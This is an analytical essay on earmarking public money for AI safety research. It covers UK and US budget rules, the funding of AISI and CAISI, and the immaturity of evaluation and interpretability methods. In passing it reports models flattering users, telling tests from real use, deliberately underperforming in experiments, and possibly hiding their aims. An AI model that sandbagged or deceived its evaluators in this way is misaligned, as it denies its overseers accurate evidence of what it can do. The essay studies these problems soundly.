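# Ring-fenced public funding for AI safety research before its methods are mature

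## What it means to ring-fence money for AI safety research

A ring-fence, or earmark, is a rule that stops an organisation from spending money given for one purpose on another. Governments have used earmarks to steer research towards subjects such as cancer, AIDS and the ethics of genome science. In the past few years, some have begun to set money aside for AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, unintended aims or misuse. Many of the field's methods are unproven, and people disagree about whether that is a reason to hold the money back until better methods exist or a reason to spend it now.

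Most AI safety research is described as alignment, interpretability or evaluation, and chatbots' tendency to flatter users can illustrate all three. Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and raters tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model can learn to agree with everybody. An alignment researcher might change the training so that a model scores better for correcting a user's mistake than for going along with it. Interpretability means working out from a model's internal computations why it behaves as it does. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever the model flatters, suppress it, and see whether the flattery stops. Evaluation means testing what a model can do or tends to do, usually before release. Without examining the internals, an evaluator can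 ask the model several hundred questions, each including a wrong opinion, and count how often the model agrees. Evaluators test for dangerous skills in a similar way, such as by letting a model attack a copy of a company's network and recording how far it gets.

In most of these arguments, AI safety research competes for money with established research, meaning work in fields with accepted methods and existing funding, inside or outside computer science. Examples include cybersecurity, software verification and the measurement of bias. Software verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Measuring bias might involve comparing how often a face-recognition system misidentifies women and men. Chemistry and medicine count too, since they draw on the same public budgets.

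AI safety research overlaps with neighbouring fields. A flaw that lets a criminal misuse an AI system, for example, is both a security problem and a safety problem. The *American Leadership in AI Act*, a bill that two congressmen introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026, would make a single federal centre responsible for reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety. Overlap with other government work was evidently expected too, because the bill would also direct the centre to avoid unnecessarily duplicating the work of existing government laboratories.

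### How public research money reaches a project

In the UK, Parliament approves each department's spending in documents called Estimates. Most research money runs through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had £13.9 billion of the £20.4 billion that the government allocated to research and development in 2025/26 (DSIT, 2025). Members of Parliament vote on a few large totals rather than on individual subjects such as chemistry or AI safety. One of these totals is capital spending, which includes research and for which DSIT sought £15.2 billion in 2026/27 (DSIT, 2026). The department then divides the money among its bodies. The largest, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), gets about £9.2 billion and passes much of it to research councils, each responsible for a group of subjects. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which covers computer science,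 had £640 million in 2025/26. A council invites proposals, other scientists in the field score them (peer review), a panel ranks them, and the council funds projects from the top of the list until the money runs out.

In DSIT's breakdown of UKRI's budget for 2026/27, applicant-led research, where the researchers choose the subject, gets £815 million, or about 9 per cent of the total. Another £2,258 million is quality-related funding, of the kind that Research England, the arm of UKRI that supports English universities, distributes by formula. A further £1,924 million goes to government and societal priorities, where the broad subject is chosen before any competition opens. An earmark for AI safety would therefore add more steering to a system that already has a good deal of it.

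American funding follows a similar route, with Congress giving money to an agency that awards it by competition. For fiscal 2026 Congress settled on $8.8 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, after the administration had asked for a 57 per cent cut. Senate Democrats estimated that this would support 10,000 new awards, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. Control over awards is in dispute, and the stopgap budget that Congress passed for autumn 2026 temporarily blocks a rule that would give political appointees more control over federal grants, according to JNS's *House passes stopgap spending bill, averting pre-election shutdown*.

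### Where the fence can go

The simplest ring-fence is a sum assigned to a programme. Its wording matters because the sum can be a floor or a ceiling, and only a floor protects the activity it names. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft spending bill for 2027, contains both a floor ("not less than" $16.4 million for enforcing certain trade duties against China) and a ceiling ("not to exceed" $294,300 for official entertaining abroad). Money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, came with a ceiling. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* describes "up to $10 million" for the centre in fiscal 2026, within $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Read literally,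 that wording protects the agency's other AI research by capping CAISI's share, but guarantees CAISI no money. A general clause in the same package gave CAISI some protection by requiring agencies to get congressional approval to cut a programme's funding by more than 5 per cent.

In Britain, HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* (2025) bars departments from moving money across a policy ring-fence except as their spending settlements allow. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), this means savings inside a ring-fenced budget may not pay for pressures elsewhere without the Treasury's express permission. The Treasury can also agree to relax a ring-fence. DSIT's list of ring-fenced items for 2026/27 has two headings: depreciation and financial transactions, meaning loans and investments. The financial transactions include £49.8 million for Sovereign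 AI, a programme that buys stakes in AI start-ups. The list does not include the £60 million for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

A fixed share reserves a percentage of a larger budget, as in the proposal that companies and public funders put at least a third of their AI research money into safety. Unlike a fixed sum, it rises and falls with that budget. NSF had $9.1 billion in fiscal 2025. Suppose 1 per cent of that, $91 million, had been reserved for AI safety. Under the actual 2026 budget of $8.8 billion, a fixed share would have shrunk to $88 million, while a fixed sum would have stayed at $91 million and left other fields to absorb the whole cut. Had the 57 per cent cut gone through, the share would have fallen to about $39 million, and the fixed sum would have taken up 2.3 per cent of the remaining budget. A fixed sum therefore protects AI safety at the expense of other fields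 when the budget falls, but lets it fall behind them when the budget grows. A fixed share requires a definition of the larger budget as well as of AI safety.

Governments can also create a dedicated institute, such as AISI. Because an institute has staff, premises and a director, cutting its funding is more visible than shrinking a grant programme. But an institute with its own budget line need not have a legal ring-fence. The plans DSIT (2025) published in October 2025 include a budget line for AISI through to 2029/30, but the department describes all the figures as "a guide" and remains free to move money away from programmes that underspend or disappoint. An institute may also survive while its purpose changes. CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that the Trump administration removed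 "safety" from the name, which officials linked to a shift in focus towards innovation and standards.

The weakest form of ring-fence is a law that authorises spending without providing the money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) describes the two steps Congress normally takes to fund an agency or programme. An authorisation is a law that creates the agency or programme and defines what it may do. It may also name a sum that Congress may later provide. An appropriation is the law that lets the agency commit and pay out money. This separation rests on House rules dating from 1837 and Senate rules dating from 1850. Congress may appropriate less than the authorised sum, or nothing, even if the authorising law contains the words "not less than". That phrase sets a minimum in an appropriation but is only a recommendation in an authorisation.

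Congress also funds programmes whose authorisation has lapsed. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) linked $461 billion of appropriations for 2022 to 422 expired authorisations. The one real exception to the two-step pattern is that some authorising laws provide the money themselves. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* puts well over half of federal spending in this class, including most of the big benefit programmes. A research earmark in that form would not depend on an annual vote, but neither of the two CAISI bills of 2026 uses it.

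Those bills would authorise funding but not guarantee it. The April 2026 bill would have the government establish the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations", with $10 million authorised for fiscal 2027 and an expiry date six years after enactment. In June the House science committee advanced a separate bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That bill would authorise $20 million a year, though Obernolte thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment to that effect and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

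Authorising these amounts does not provide the money. CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026, and the stopgap budget keeps federal agencies at current levels until 11 December 2026, as ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* reported. An authorisation does give an agency some permanence. Obernolte says he wants to stop each new administration from setting up a new agency, and Saturno notes that an agency's legal duties survive even when Congress fails to fund them properly.

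### Three questions that people run together

Ring-fencing this money before the methods are mature raises three questions. The first is whether to spend public money on AI safety at all, which depends on how serious the harms might be and whether companies would do the research anyway. The second is whether to protect that money from competing uses, a budgeting question that would arise even for a field whose methods everybody trusted. The third is whether to start before reliable methods exist. The answer depends on what counts as a mature method, which here means one whose results are valid, repeatable and informative about cases outside the test.

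Whether the state should fund AI safety research, whether it should protect that budget, and whether it should begin before the methods are mature are separate questions. A person might want the state to pay for alignment research and still want alignment researchers to compete for grants with everybody else. Another might want a protected budget, but only for testing methods that have already proved themselves. Beginning early can also mean two things, relying on immature methods to judge AI systems or paying people to improve the methods. The April bill lists advancing the "measurement science" of AI reliability and safety as CAISI's first purpose, which is money for improving the methods.

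Budget rules make it hard to reserve money now and spend it once the methods are ready. A British department of DSIT's size may carry forward at most 1.5 per cent of its capital budget from one year to the next, about £228 million across everything it does, and only if it forecasts the underspend in time. HM Treasury then subtracts whatever the department carried in from the year before, so the savings cannot accumulate. Investment programmes with more than £50 million a year can carry forward up to 20 per cent of their budget, but only if they keep to their original timetable, which rules out waiting for better methods. The US Congress has more freedom because it can make an appropriation available for longer. The draft spending bill for 2027, for example, would let a trade agency keep $102 million of its $590 million available until September 2028. That adds about a year, which may or may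 not be long enough for a research field to mature.

### The two cases, premise by premise

The case for waiting runs as follows.

- **W1.** Most AI safety methods are not yet mature. Their results may be invalid, other teams may fail to repeat them, or they may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test.
- **W2.** Research with immature methods yields little dependable knowledge, and it can do damage if officials mistake a weak test for proof that a system is safe.
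- **W3.** Reserved money has a price. It causes displacement, which is the loss of money, people or equipment to other research because an earmark drew them away. A young field also has limited absorptive capacity: with the researchers and equipment it has, it can spend only so much well in a given period.
- **W4.** Waiting has option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Methods will improve in the meantime through work already under way, and a government that has waited can then fund the ones that turned out to work.

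So governments should not reserve money for AI safety research until its methods are mature.

The case for acting early starts from the harm.

- **E1.** AI systems may cause serious harm before safety methods would mature at the present level of public funding.
- **E2.** Methods mature because people work on them. The money for researchers, equipment and failed attempts has to come first.
- **E3.** Without a reserve, too little of this work will happen. Companies have weak reasons to pay for research whose benefits go mostly to others, and peer reviewers tend to favour proposals that use accepted methods.
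- **E4.** The reserve is worth its price, either because enough of it is additional money (funding that would not have gone to research without the earmark) or because the research it buys is worth more than the research it displaces.

So governments should reserve money now.

Only some of the arguments in the two lists oppose each other directly. W4 and E2 conflict over whether methods get better while a government waits, and W3 and E4 conflict over where the money comes from and what is lost. Nothing in the second list opposes W1; a supporter of early funding can fully accept it, and E2 more or less assumes it. The second case needs E3 to justify a ring-fence in particular. Without it, the other three arguments would support spending on AI safety research, but the money could go through an ordinary grant competition. W1 and W2 are not specific to ring-fencing either. If they are right,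 they count against paying for such research from any budget, reserved or not.

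## The public funds that already exist

Britain has gone further than most governments in funding AI safety research, and has done so without a new law. In April 2023 ministers gave £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The taskforce's job included getting British industry to adopt these models. That November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks, and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, argued that the government's plans for AI-led growth depended on mitigating the technology's risks, and he tied that work to national security. Ministers also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government kept funding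 the body while its purpose shifted twice in under two years.

### AISI's budget and the October 2026 top-up

AISI had £66 million in 2025/26. DSIT plans to cut this by 9 per cent to £60 million in 2026/27 and hold it there until 2029/30, providing £240 million over four years to "maintain current operations". If inflation ran at 2 per cent, the £60 million of 2029/30 would buy about what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. Over the same period, UKRI's budget rises by 8 per cent. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, including a programme called Safeguarded AI, rises from £220 million to £400 million. DSIT also committed to looking for chances to give ARIA more, but made no such commitment for AISI. So as of October 2025, DSIT wasn't planning for AI safety research to grow, at least not through AISI.

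A year later the government changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing and research and for developing technical standards. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

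The size of this increase depends on how many years it covers, and the announcement gives no period for AISI's money. It does for some smaller items, such as HM Treasury's £23 million over three years for an institute studying the economics of AI. If all £120 million arrives by March 2030, AISI's total for the four years rises by half, to £360 million. AISI would have £100 million a year if the new money were spread evenly over the last three of those years. If it were all spent in 2027/28, AISI's funding would rise to £180 million for that year and then fall back to £60 million, which would be a bad way to fund a body that needs to hire and keep specialists.

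It is harder to tell whether the £120 million is additional money. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade association techUK counted the Budget's spending on AI security and cyber defence as new, but described the money for quantum technology as repackaged. techUK had lobbied for a bigger AISI budget, so it had reason to welcome the announcement, but its reading of the AI money is more credible because it pointed out repackaging elsewhere.

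Money that is new to AISI may not be new to research, though. In HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government promised that its Budget policy was fully funded, meaning that taxes or savings elsewhere would pay for it, not extra borrowing. If DSIT had to find the £120 million within the £58.5 billion it plans to spend on research and development over the four years, other research would lose that amount, about 0.2 per cent of the budget. If the loss were spread widely enough, it would be nearly impossible to trace to any particular field, which makes displacement difficult to prove or rule out.

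The rest of the October package is easy to mistake for AI safety funding. techUK added up more than £415 million for "AI security", of which AISI's share is £120 million. Most of the remainder pays for using AI to defend against other threats:

- £165 million goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.
- £60 million goes to a "National Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to defend networks.
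- £70 million goes to a centre that will use AI tools to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

These programmes may well reduce the harm that criminals can do with AI, and some of their work will probably overlap with AI safety research. But none of them mainly aims to make AI systems themselves safer, so quoting £415 million as Britain's new AI safety money overstates it by a factor of about three. Two other items come closer. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Part of a £60 million procurement scheme will pay companies for products in AI security, assurance and safe adoption. Neither is mainly research funding, though researchers could learn a good deal from the unit's investigations if it publishes them.

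AISI's workload is growing along with its budget. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists new work for the institute: publishing details of international standards before the next G20 meeting, making its expertise available to other countries, and helping AI companies with independent evaluations of their models. This work needs the same sort of people as research does, and some of the £120 million will presumably go on it, leaving less for improving the methods.

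The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter from AISI that Burnham relied on. The institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". It also thought, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. In effect AISI accepts both W1, that the methods are immature, and something close to E1, that serious harm may arrive before they mature. A publicly funded institute has an interest in finding that its subject is urgent, which is a reason to give its view on E1 somewhat less weight. Its admission about the methods is more persuasive because it casts doubt on the institute's own tools.

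### Testing inside the institute and grants outside it

AISI is a directorate of DSIT that researches the capabilities and effects of advanced AI and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. It also gives grants to outside researchers. DSIT's plans contain one figure for all of this, and the October announcement gives one figure for testing, research and standards together. The split between testing and grants matters because an official who has to test a model before its release must use the methods available at the time, while a grant-holder can spend two years developing a better one. Someone who accepts W2, the worry that officials will mistake a weak test for proof of safety, has much more reason to object to the testing than to the grants.

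AISI opened the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the first of its two main grant schemes, in 2024 in partnership with UKRI. "Systemic" research studies the setting in which people use AI, such as a hospital, a bank or a power grid, as well as the model. A project might study what happens when many banks rely on the same model and it fails for all of them at once. Over 300 applicants competed for 20 awards of up to £200,000, so about one in 15 succeeded and the round cost at most £4 million. Grants of that size can pay for a researcher or two and some computing time, but not for a new laboratory.

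The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 with £15 million, is larger. By February 2026 it had grown to more than £27 million. It made some 60 awards from about 800 applicants, or about one in 13. Spread over 60 awards, £27 million averages £450,000 each, although grants vary and some of the support comes as computing time. Some of the money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud-computing business also contributed.

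That private money is relevant to E3, the claim that companies have weak reasons to pay for research whose benefits go mostly to others. It shows that companies will pay for some of this research. But they joined a scheme that the government had organised, and their contributions were small for companies of their size, so the Alignment Project is weak evidence that they would have funded the same research without a public programme. A company can also decline to contribute to the next round, and AISI would then have to replace the money or shrink the scheme.

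The application figures also give limited evidence of how much more money AI safety research could absorb. The Alignment Project turned away roughly 740 applications. If even one in ten of those deserved funding, the scheme could have more than doubled its awards. But the number of applications doesn't show how good the rejected ones were, and large grants attract people who redescribe work they were already doing. The reviewers' scores would be much better evidence, particularly for the proposals that fell just below the cut-off.

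Together the two schemes total about £31 million. AISI's planned budget for the five years from 2025/26 is £306 million before the top-up, so the schemes would have used only about a tenth of it even if AISI had paid for both alone, which it didn't. The rest has to cover AISI's staff, computing, own research and any later grant rounds. Britain's reserve for AI safety is therefore so far mostly a budget for a government laboratory, and university researchers can apply for only a small part of it.

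### The United States

The American centre is much smaller. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's allocation at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. That implies about $80 million for AISI, or roughly £60 million, so the comparison probably leaves out the new £120 million, which would widen the gap.

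According to the story, the centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third since 2023. The abbreviation CAISI remains more familiar. The funding has stayed at about $10 million under all three names, but it can pay for quite different work from one year to the next, and the administration has been able to redirect the centre without a new law from Congress.

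Either of the two House bills on CAISI would make that harder by writing the centre and its duties into law. An administration could still appoint a director with other priorities or interpret "security" broadly, but only Congress could abolish the duties. The bills would do much less for the budget. The bill with more money provides for $20 million a year, which is only about a quarter of AISI's budget before the top-up, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. Until then, CAISI depends on the stopgap budget.

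CAISI mostly tests models and works on standards. The closest American equivalent to the Alignment Project was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which the NSF opened in 2023 with $20 million, some of it from the philanthropies Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It paid university researchers to work out how to design systems that learn from data and still meet safety requirements with high confidence. An autonomous vehicle, for example, has to behave safely on roads that weren't in its training data. The programme paid for the development of better methods and didn't require applicants to have reliable ones already.

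The NSF set two deadlines for proposals, in May 2023 and January 2024. A programme of this kind has no building or permanent staff, so an agency can end it by not setting another deadline. Researchers who had moved into the field for the money would then have to compete in ordinary grant rounds, against applicants whose methods the reviewers already trusted.

### Canada, Australia and the European Union

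Canada launched an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year on average. The institute has also supported the Alignment Project. Australia announced its own institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million. Both institutes are closer in scale to CAISI than to AISI.

The EU's AI Act makes the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, responsible for supervising the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission then offered contracts worth about €9 million in 2025 for outside specialists to help by assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The duty to supervise is firmer than any that AISI or CAISI has, since the Commission can't drop it without a change in the law. But the Act sets no minimum budget for research, so the Commission could in principle meet its obligations by buying tests that use existing methods,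 without funding the development of better ones.

### Which of these budgets the law protects

The sums differ in who can change them as well as in size.

| Fund | Sum | Period | Who may change it | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, planned budget | £66m, then £60m a year | 2025/26, then to 2029/30 | DSIT, within Treasury rules | Testing, in-house research, grants |
| AISI, October 2026 top-up | £120m | None given in the announcement | HM Treasury and DSIT | Testing, research, technical standards |
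| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £4m | One round, opened in 2024 | AISI and UKRI | 20 projects on AI in its social setting |
| Alignment Project | Over £27m | From July 2025 | AISI and its co-funders | About 60 alignment projects |
| CAISI | About $10m a year | Fiscal 2024 to 2026, then a stopgap | Congress, and its parent agency below the ceiling | Testing and standards |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m, partly philanthropic | Deadlines in 2023 and 2024 | NSF and its co-funders | University research |
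| Canadian institute | C$50m | Five years from 2024 | Canadian government and parliament | Research and testing |
| Australian institute | A$29.9m | Announced in November 2025 | Australian government and parliament | Testing and advice |
| EU contracts | About €9m | Offered in 2025 | European Commission | Outside help with risk assessment |

No law sets a minimum budget for AISI or CAISI. CAISI comes somewhat closer to having one because the 2026 funding deal limits cuts to programmes, but its own $10 million is a maximum.

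AISI's funding depends on plans and announcements. As a directorate, it has no separate legal existence, and ministers could merge it with another part of DSIT or close it. Parliament would have trouble spotting a cut to AISI's funding in the main figures. The memorandum DSIT sent to Parliament with its revised spending request for 2025/26 includes a breakdown of capital spending. It has a line for the Information Commissioner's Office, at £2.9 million, but none for AISI, which had more than 20 times as much.

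The same breakdown suggests how much DSIT's figures can change. In October 2025 the department put Britain's contribution to EU programmes at £2,736 million for that financial year, while the memorandum puts it at £2,028 million. The two tables may not count exactly the same things, but the £708 million difference is more than ten times AISI's budget for the year. An underspend on that scale could let a department expand a small institute quickly, but a shortfall elsewhere could just as easily tempt it to cut the institute's budget.

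Parliament created ARIA by an Act in 2022, and ministers may not dissolve it for ten years. But the Act leaves its annual budget to the government, so DSIT could keep ARIA open and still give it much less than planned. A similar statute for AISI would protect the institute from closure but not from cuts to its research budget.

For the next year or two, the grants AISI has already signed are probably the firmest commitments, because DSIT can cut a planned budget more easily than it can withdraw from an agreement with a university. AISI's longer-term money is less certain because the government intends to hold another spending review, which could replace the £60 million a year before 2029/30 and determine whether the institute keeps its larger budget once the £120 million runs out.

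## What a mature method is, and which AI safety methods qualify

A government that plans to fund AI safety research once its methods are mature needs a way to tell when they are. Maturity depends partly on whether a method measures what it is meant to measure, gives the same result when repeated, and is useful outside the test, and partly on whether the people who use it agree on what good work looks like. The first three are easiest to see in fields that have worked on them for decades, such as medicine and car safety.

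### Four tests of a method

A clinical trial is supposed to measure a drug's effect. If doctors chose who got the drug, they might pick the healthier patients, and the trial would partly measure their choices. To isolate the drug's effect, researchers assign patients at random and, where they can, keep both patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug and who got a placebo.

Other teams can reproduce a crash test's result because the test follows a published specification. A laboratory drives a car into a barrier at a set speed, with a dummy full of sensors in the driver's seat. The specification covers the speed, the barrier and the dummy, so a second laboratory testing another car of the same model should get much the same readings. If it doesn't, somebody has made a mistake that the two laboratories can track down.

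A laboratory crash test is useful because cars that do well in it also tend to protect people on the road, which researchers can check against accident records. The test becomes less predictive as real crashes differ more from it. Clinical trials have the same limitation. The volunteers may be younger and healthier than the people who eventually take the drug, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approving it.

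The remaining test is whether practitioners agree on what counts as good practice. Two statisticians who disagree about a drug will usually agree that researchers should name their main outcome before a trial begins and should not switch to a more flattering one halfway through. A funder can therefore reject a badly designed trial without deciding which statistician is right about the drug.

A method can pass all four tests and still be far from perfect. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that randomised trials can't cover every kind of patient or remove all risk, but they make claims about treatments more reliable than unstructured practice would. It would be unreasonable to hold AI safety methods to a higher standard before calling them mature.

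Even so, predicting behaviour outside the test is unusually hard in AI safety, because the claim is often that something will never happen. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent. So the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million requests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a fair sample of what users will send, which they won't be if some users are looking for requests that get through.

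Aircraft designers work to a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie uses that figure only as an analogy, because AI researchers have no long accident record to calculate from, the systems keep changing, and nobody can list all the ways they might fail.

### The claim that alignment is "pre-paradigmatic"

Some alignment researchers call their own field "pre-paradigmatic", which implies that it fails the test of agreement. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists in a field keep arguing about its foundations until they share a paradigm, meaning a set of model solutions and standards for judging which problems matter and what counts as solving one.

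The term arguably applies to alignment. In most sciences, rival theories predict different results, and an experiment can decide between them. But rival approaches to alignment often disagree mainly about systems more capable than any that exist. A researcher who thinks techniques will carry over from present models can count a success on a present model as progress. Another, who expects a much more capable system to hide its aims, may think the same success shows almost nothing. More experiments of the same kind won't settle this, because the two disagree about what the experiments are evidence of. Some researchers add that the first failure of a very capable system might be irreversible, which would rule out learning by trial and error.

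*We have no science of safe AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, goes further and treats safe AI as an unsolved scientific problem with no established framework for managing the risks. It concludes that governments should fund the development of such a science, whereas others would wait for the methods to mature before funding them.

The label itself proves little, however. AI safety researchers have had a common list of problems for about a decade. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five:

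- harmful side effects
- systems that exploit flaws in their reward
- overseeing work that people can't easily check
- exploring safely while learning
- coping with conditions unlike the training data

That falls short of a paradigm, since researchers can share a problem without agreeing on what would solve it, but it's more common ground than the label "pre-paradigmatic" suggests. People working on a problem also tend to think it's unlike any other. And historians usually recognise a new paradigm only afterwards, so a government can't use the label to estimate how long it would have to wait for one.

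A more serious objection is that practitioners can agree and all be wrong. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately analyzed the scans without correcting for thousands of simultaneous comparisons, an omission that was common at the time, and found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the case as a warning to AI researchers, but it's also a warning about paradigms, because neuroscientists had shared standards that let through false results. Agreement should therefore count for much less than the other three tests when a method hasn't passed them.

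The best figures on agreement in AI safety come from *Expert Survey*, by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025). They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability. Tractability meant how far a modest investment would advance the area. Only 53 took part, between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background were academics, most of the rest worked in industry or for non-profits, and one worked mainly for a government. Each person rated only the areas they knew, so many of the averages come from three to 16 people.

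The respondents agreed most about evaluating and monitoring models, and disagreed most about designing AI systems that people can verify. Scores for the latter had a variance of about 2.8, out of a maximum of roughly 4 on a five-point scale, so the 12 raters must have been close to splitting into two camps. Calling the whole field mature or immature hides this difference between areas. But the survey has an important limitation as evidence of maturity, because researchers can agree that evaluation is worth funding and still disagree about what a good evaluation is.

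### Evaluations: good instruments with a short range

Some evaluators publish enough detail for other people to find their mistakes, which is a large part of what makes a method repeatable. One is METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the length of a task to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes. METR publishes its data and code, and in March 2026 it corrected an error in its statistics.

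The measure has a limited range. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). To estimate the 50 per cent point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and with so few long tasks, a capable enough model fails too few. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The measure therefore stopped working well for the most capable models, the ones safety officials most need to know about.

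Even within that range, the measurements are quite noisy. METR (2026) estimated in March that errors in the human times may have inflated the best models' horizons. Correcting them might cut those horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no cut to a 60 per cent cut, which would reduce a reported horizon of ten hours to four. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 sat. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could train on similar ones, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter replied that the upward trend rests on six years of results and on similar trends in other datasets. Both points seem partly right. The trend is enough for forecasting AI progress in general, but an official deciding about one model's release depends on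 that model's score.

Predictions are even weaker for tasks outside the test. METR's (2026) note on the measure's limits cites follow-up work in which time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of only one to three minutes on such work. METR also expects its figures to overstate how well models would do in ordinary jobs, because its tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them. Given these caveats, a time horizon doesn't show how well a model will do office work, let alone how much harm it could cause.

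Other evaluations have the same problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, is the broadest survey of the evidence. In one study it cites, language models tuned to sound warm made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories 10 to 30 percentage points more often, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In another, models that did well on medical benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use, across more than 300,000 interactions. Bengio and colleagues also doubt that many benchmarks measure what they are meant to, partly because a model can often pick the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut.

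Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, is more flexible than a fixed benchmark but harder to repeat. The result depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and what tools the model can use. A crash-test laboratory fixes the equivalent details in advance, but a red team that fixed all of them would lose the freedom to improvise that makes it useful, so it may be worth accepting some loss of repeatability.

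Models can also respond to being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. Similarly, until 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Regulators could respond by measuring exhaust on the road. AI evaluators can likewise study records of real use, but for the most dangerous behaviour that means waiting for the harm to happen.

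### Interpretability: findings in networks that have learned nothing

If interpretability worked, it would avoid some of the problems with behavioural tests, because researchers could read a model's internal computations instead of trusting how it behaves in a test. But several interpretability methods produce convincing findings where there is nothing to find. In one demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers set the internal values of BERT, an older language model, at random, so that it had learned nothing. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the positive sentences from the negative ones, which it did better than chance.

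Different words produce different activity even in a random network, and a probe can learn to use those differences. Interpretability researchers usually want to know whether the network uses the information about the review, but a probe's success shows only that the information is present somewhere inside the network.

Researchers can correct for this fairly easily by running the same analysis on a trained model and on a randomised copy, and counting only the difference between the results. For probes, this removed some of the false findings and made the remaining effects considerably smaller. AI researchers have been slow to use this check, which neuroscientists can't run because they can't randomise a brain.

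Randomised copies don't help when several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well. Suppose a researcher suppresses the pattern of activity that accompanies a chatbot's flattery, and the flattery continues. The pattern might have had nothing to do with the flattery, or it might have contributed to it until she blocked it and another part of the network took over, since large networks often contain several routes to the same behaviour. To tell these cases apart, she would have to block several routes in combination, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the model.

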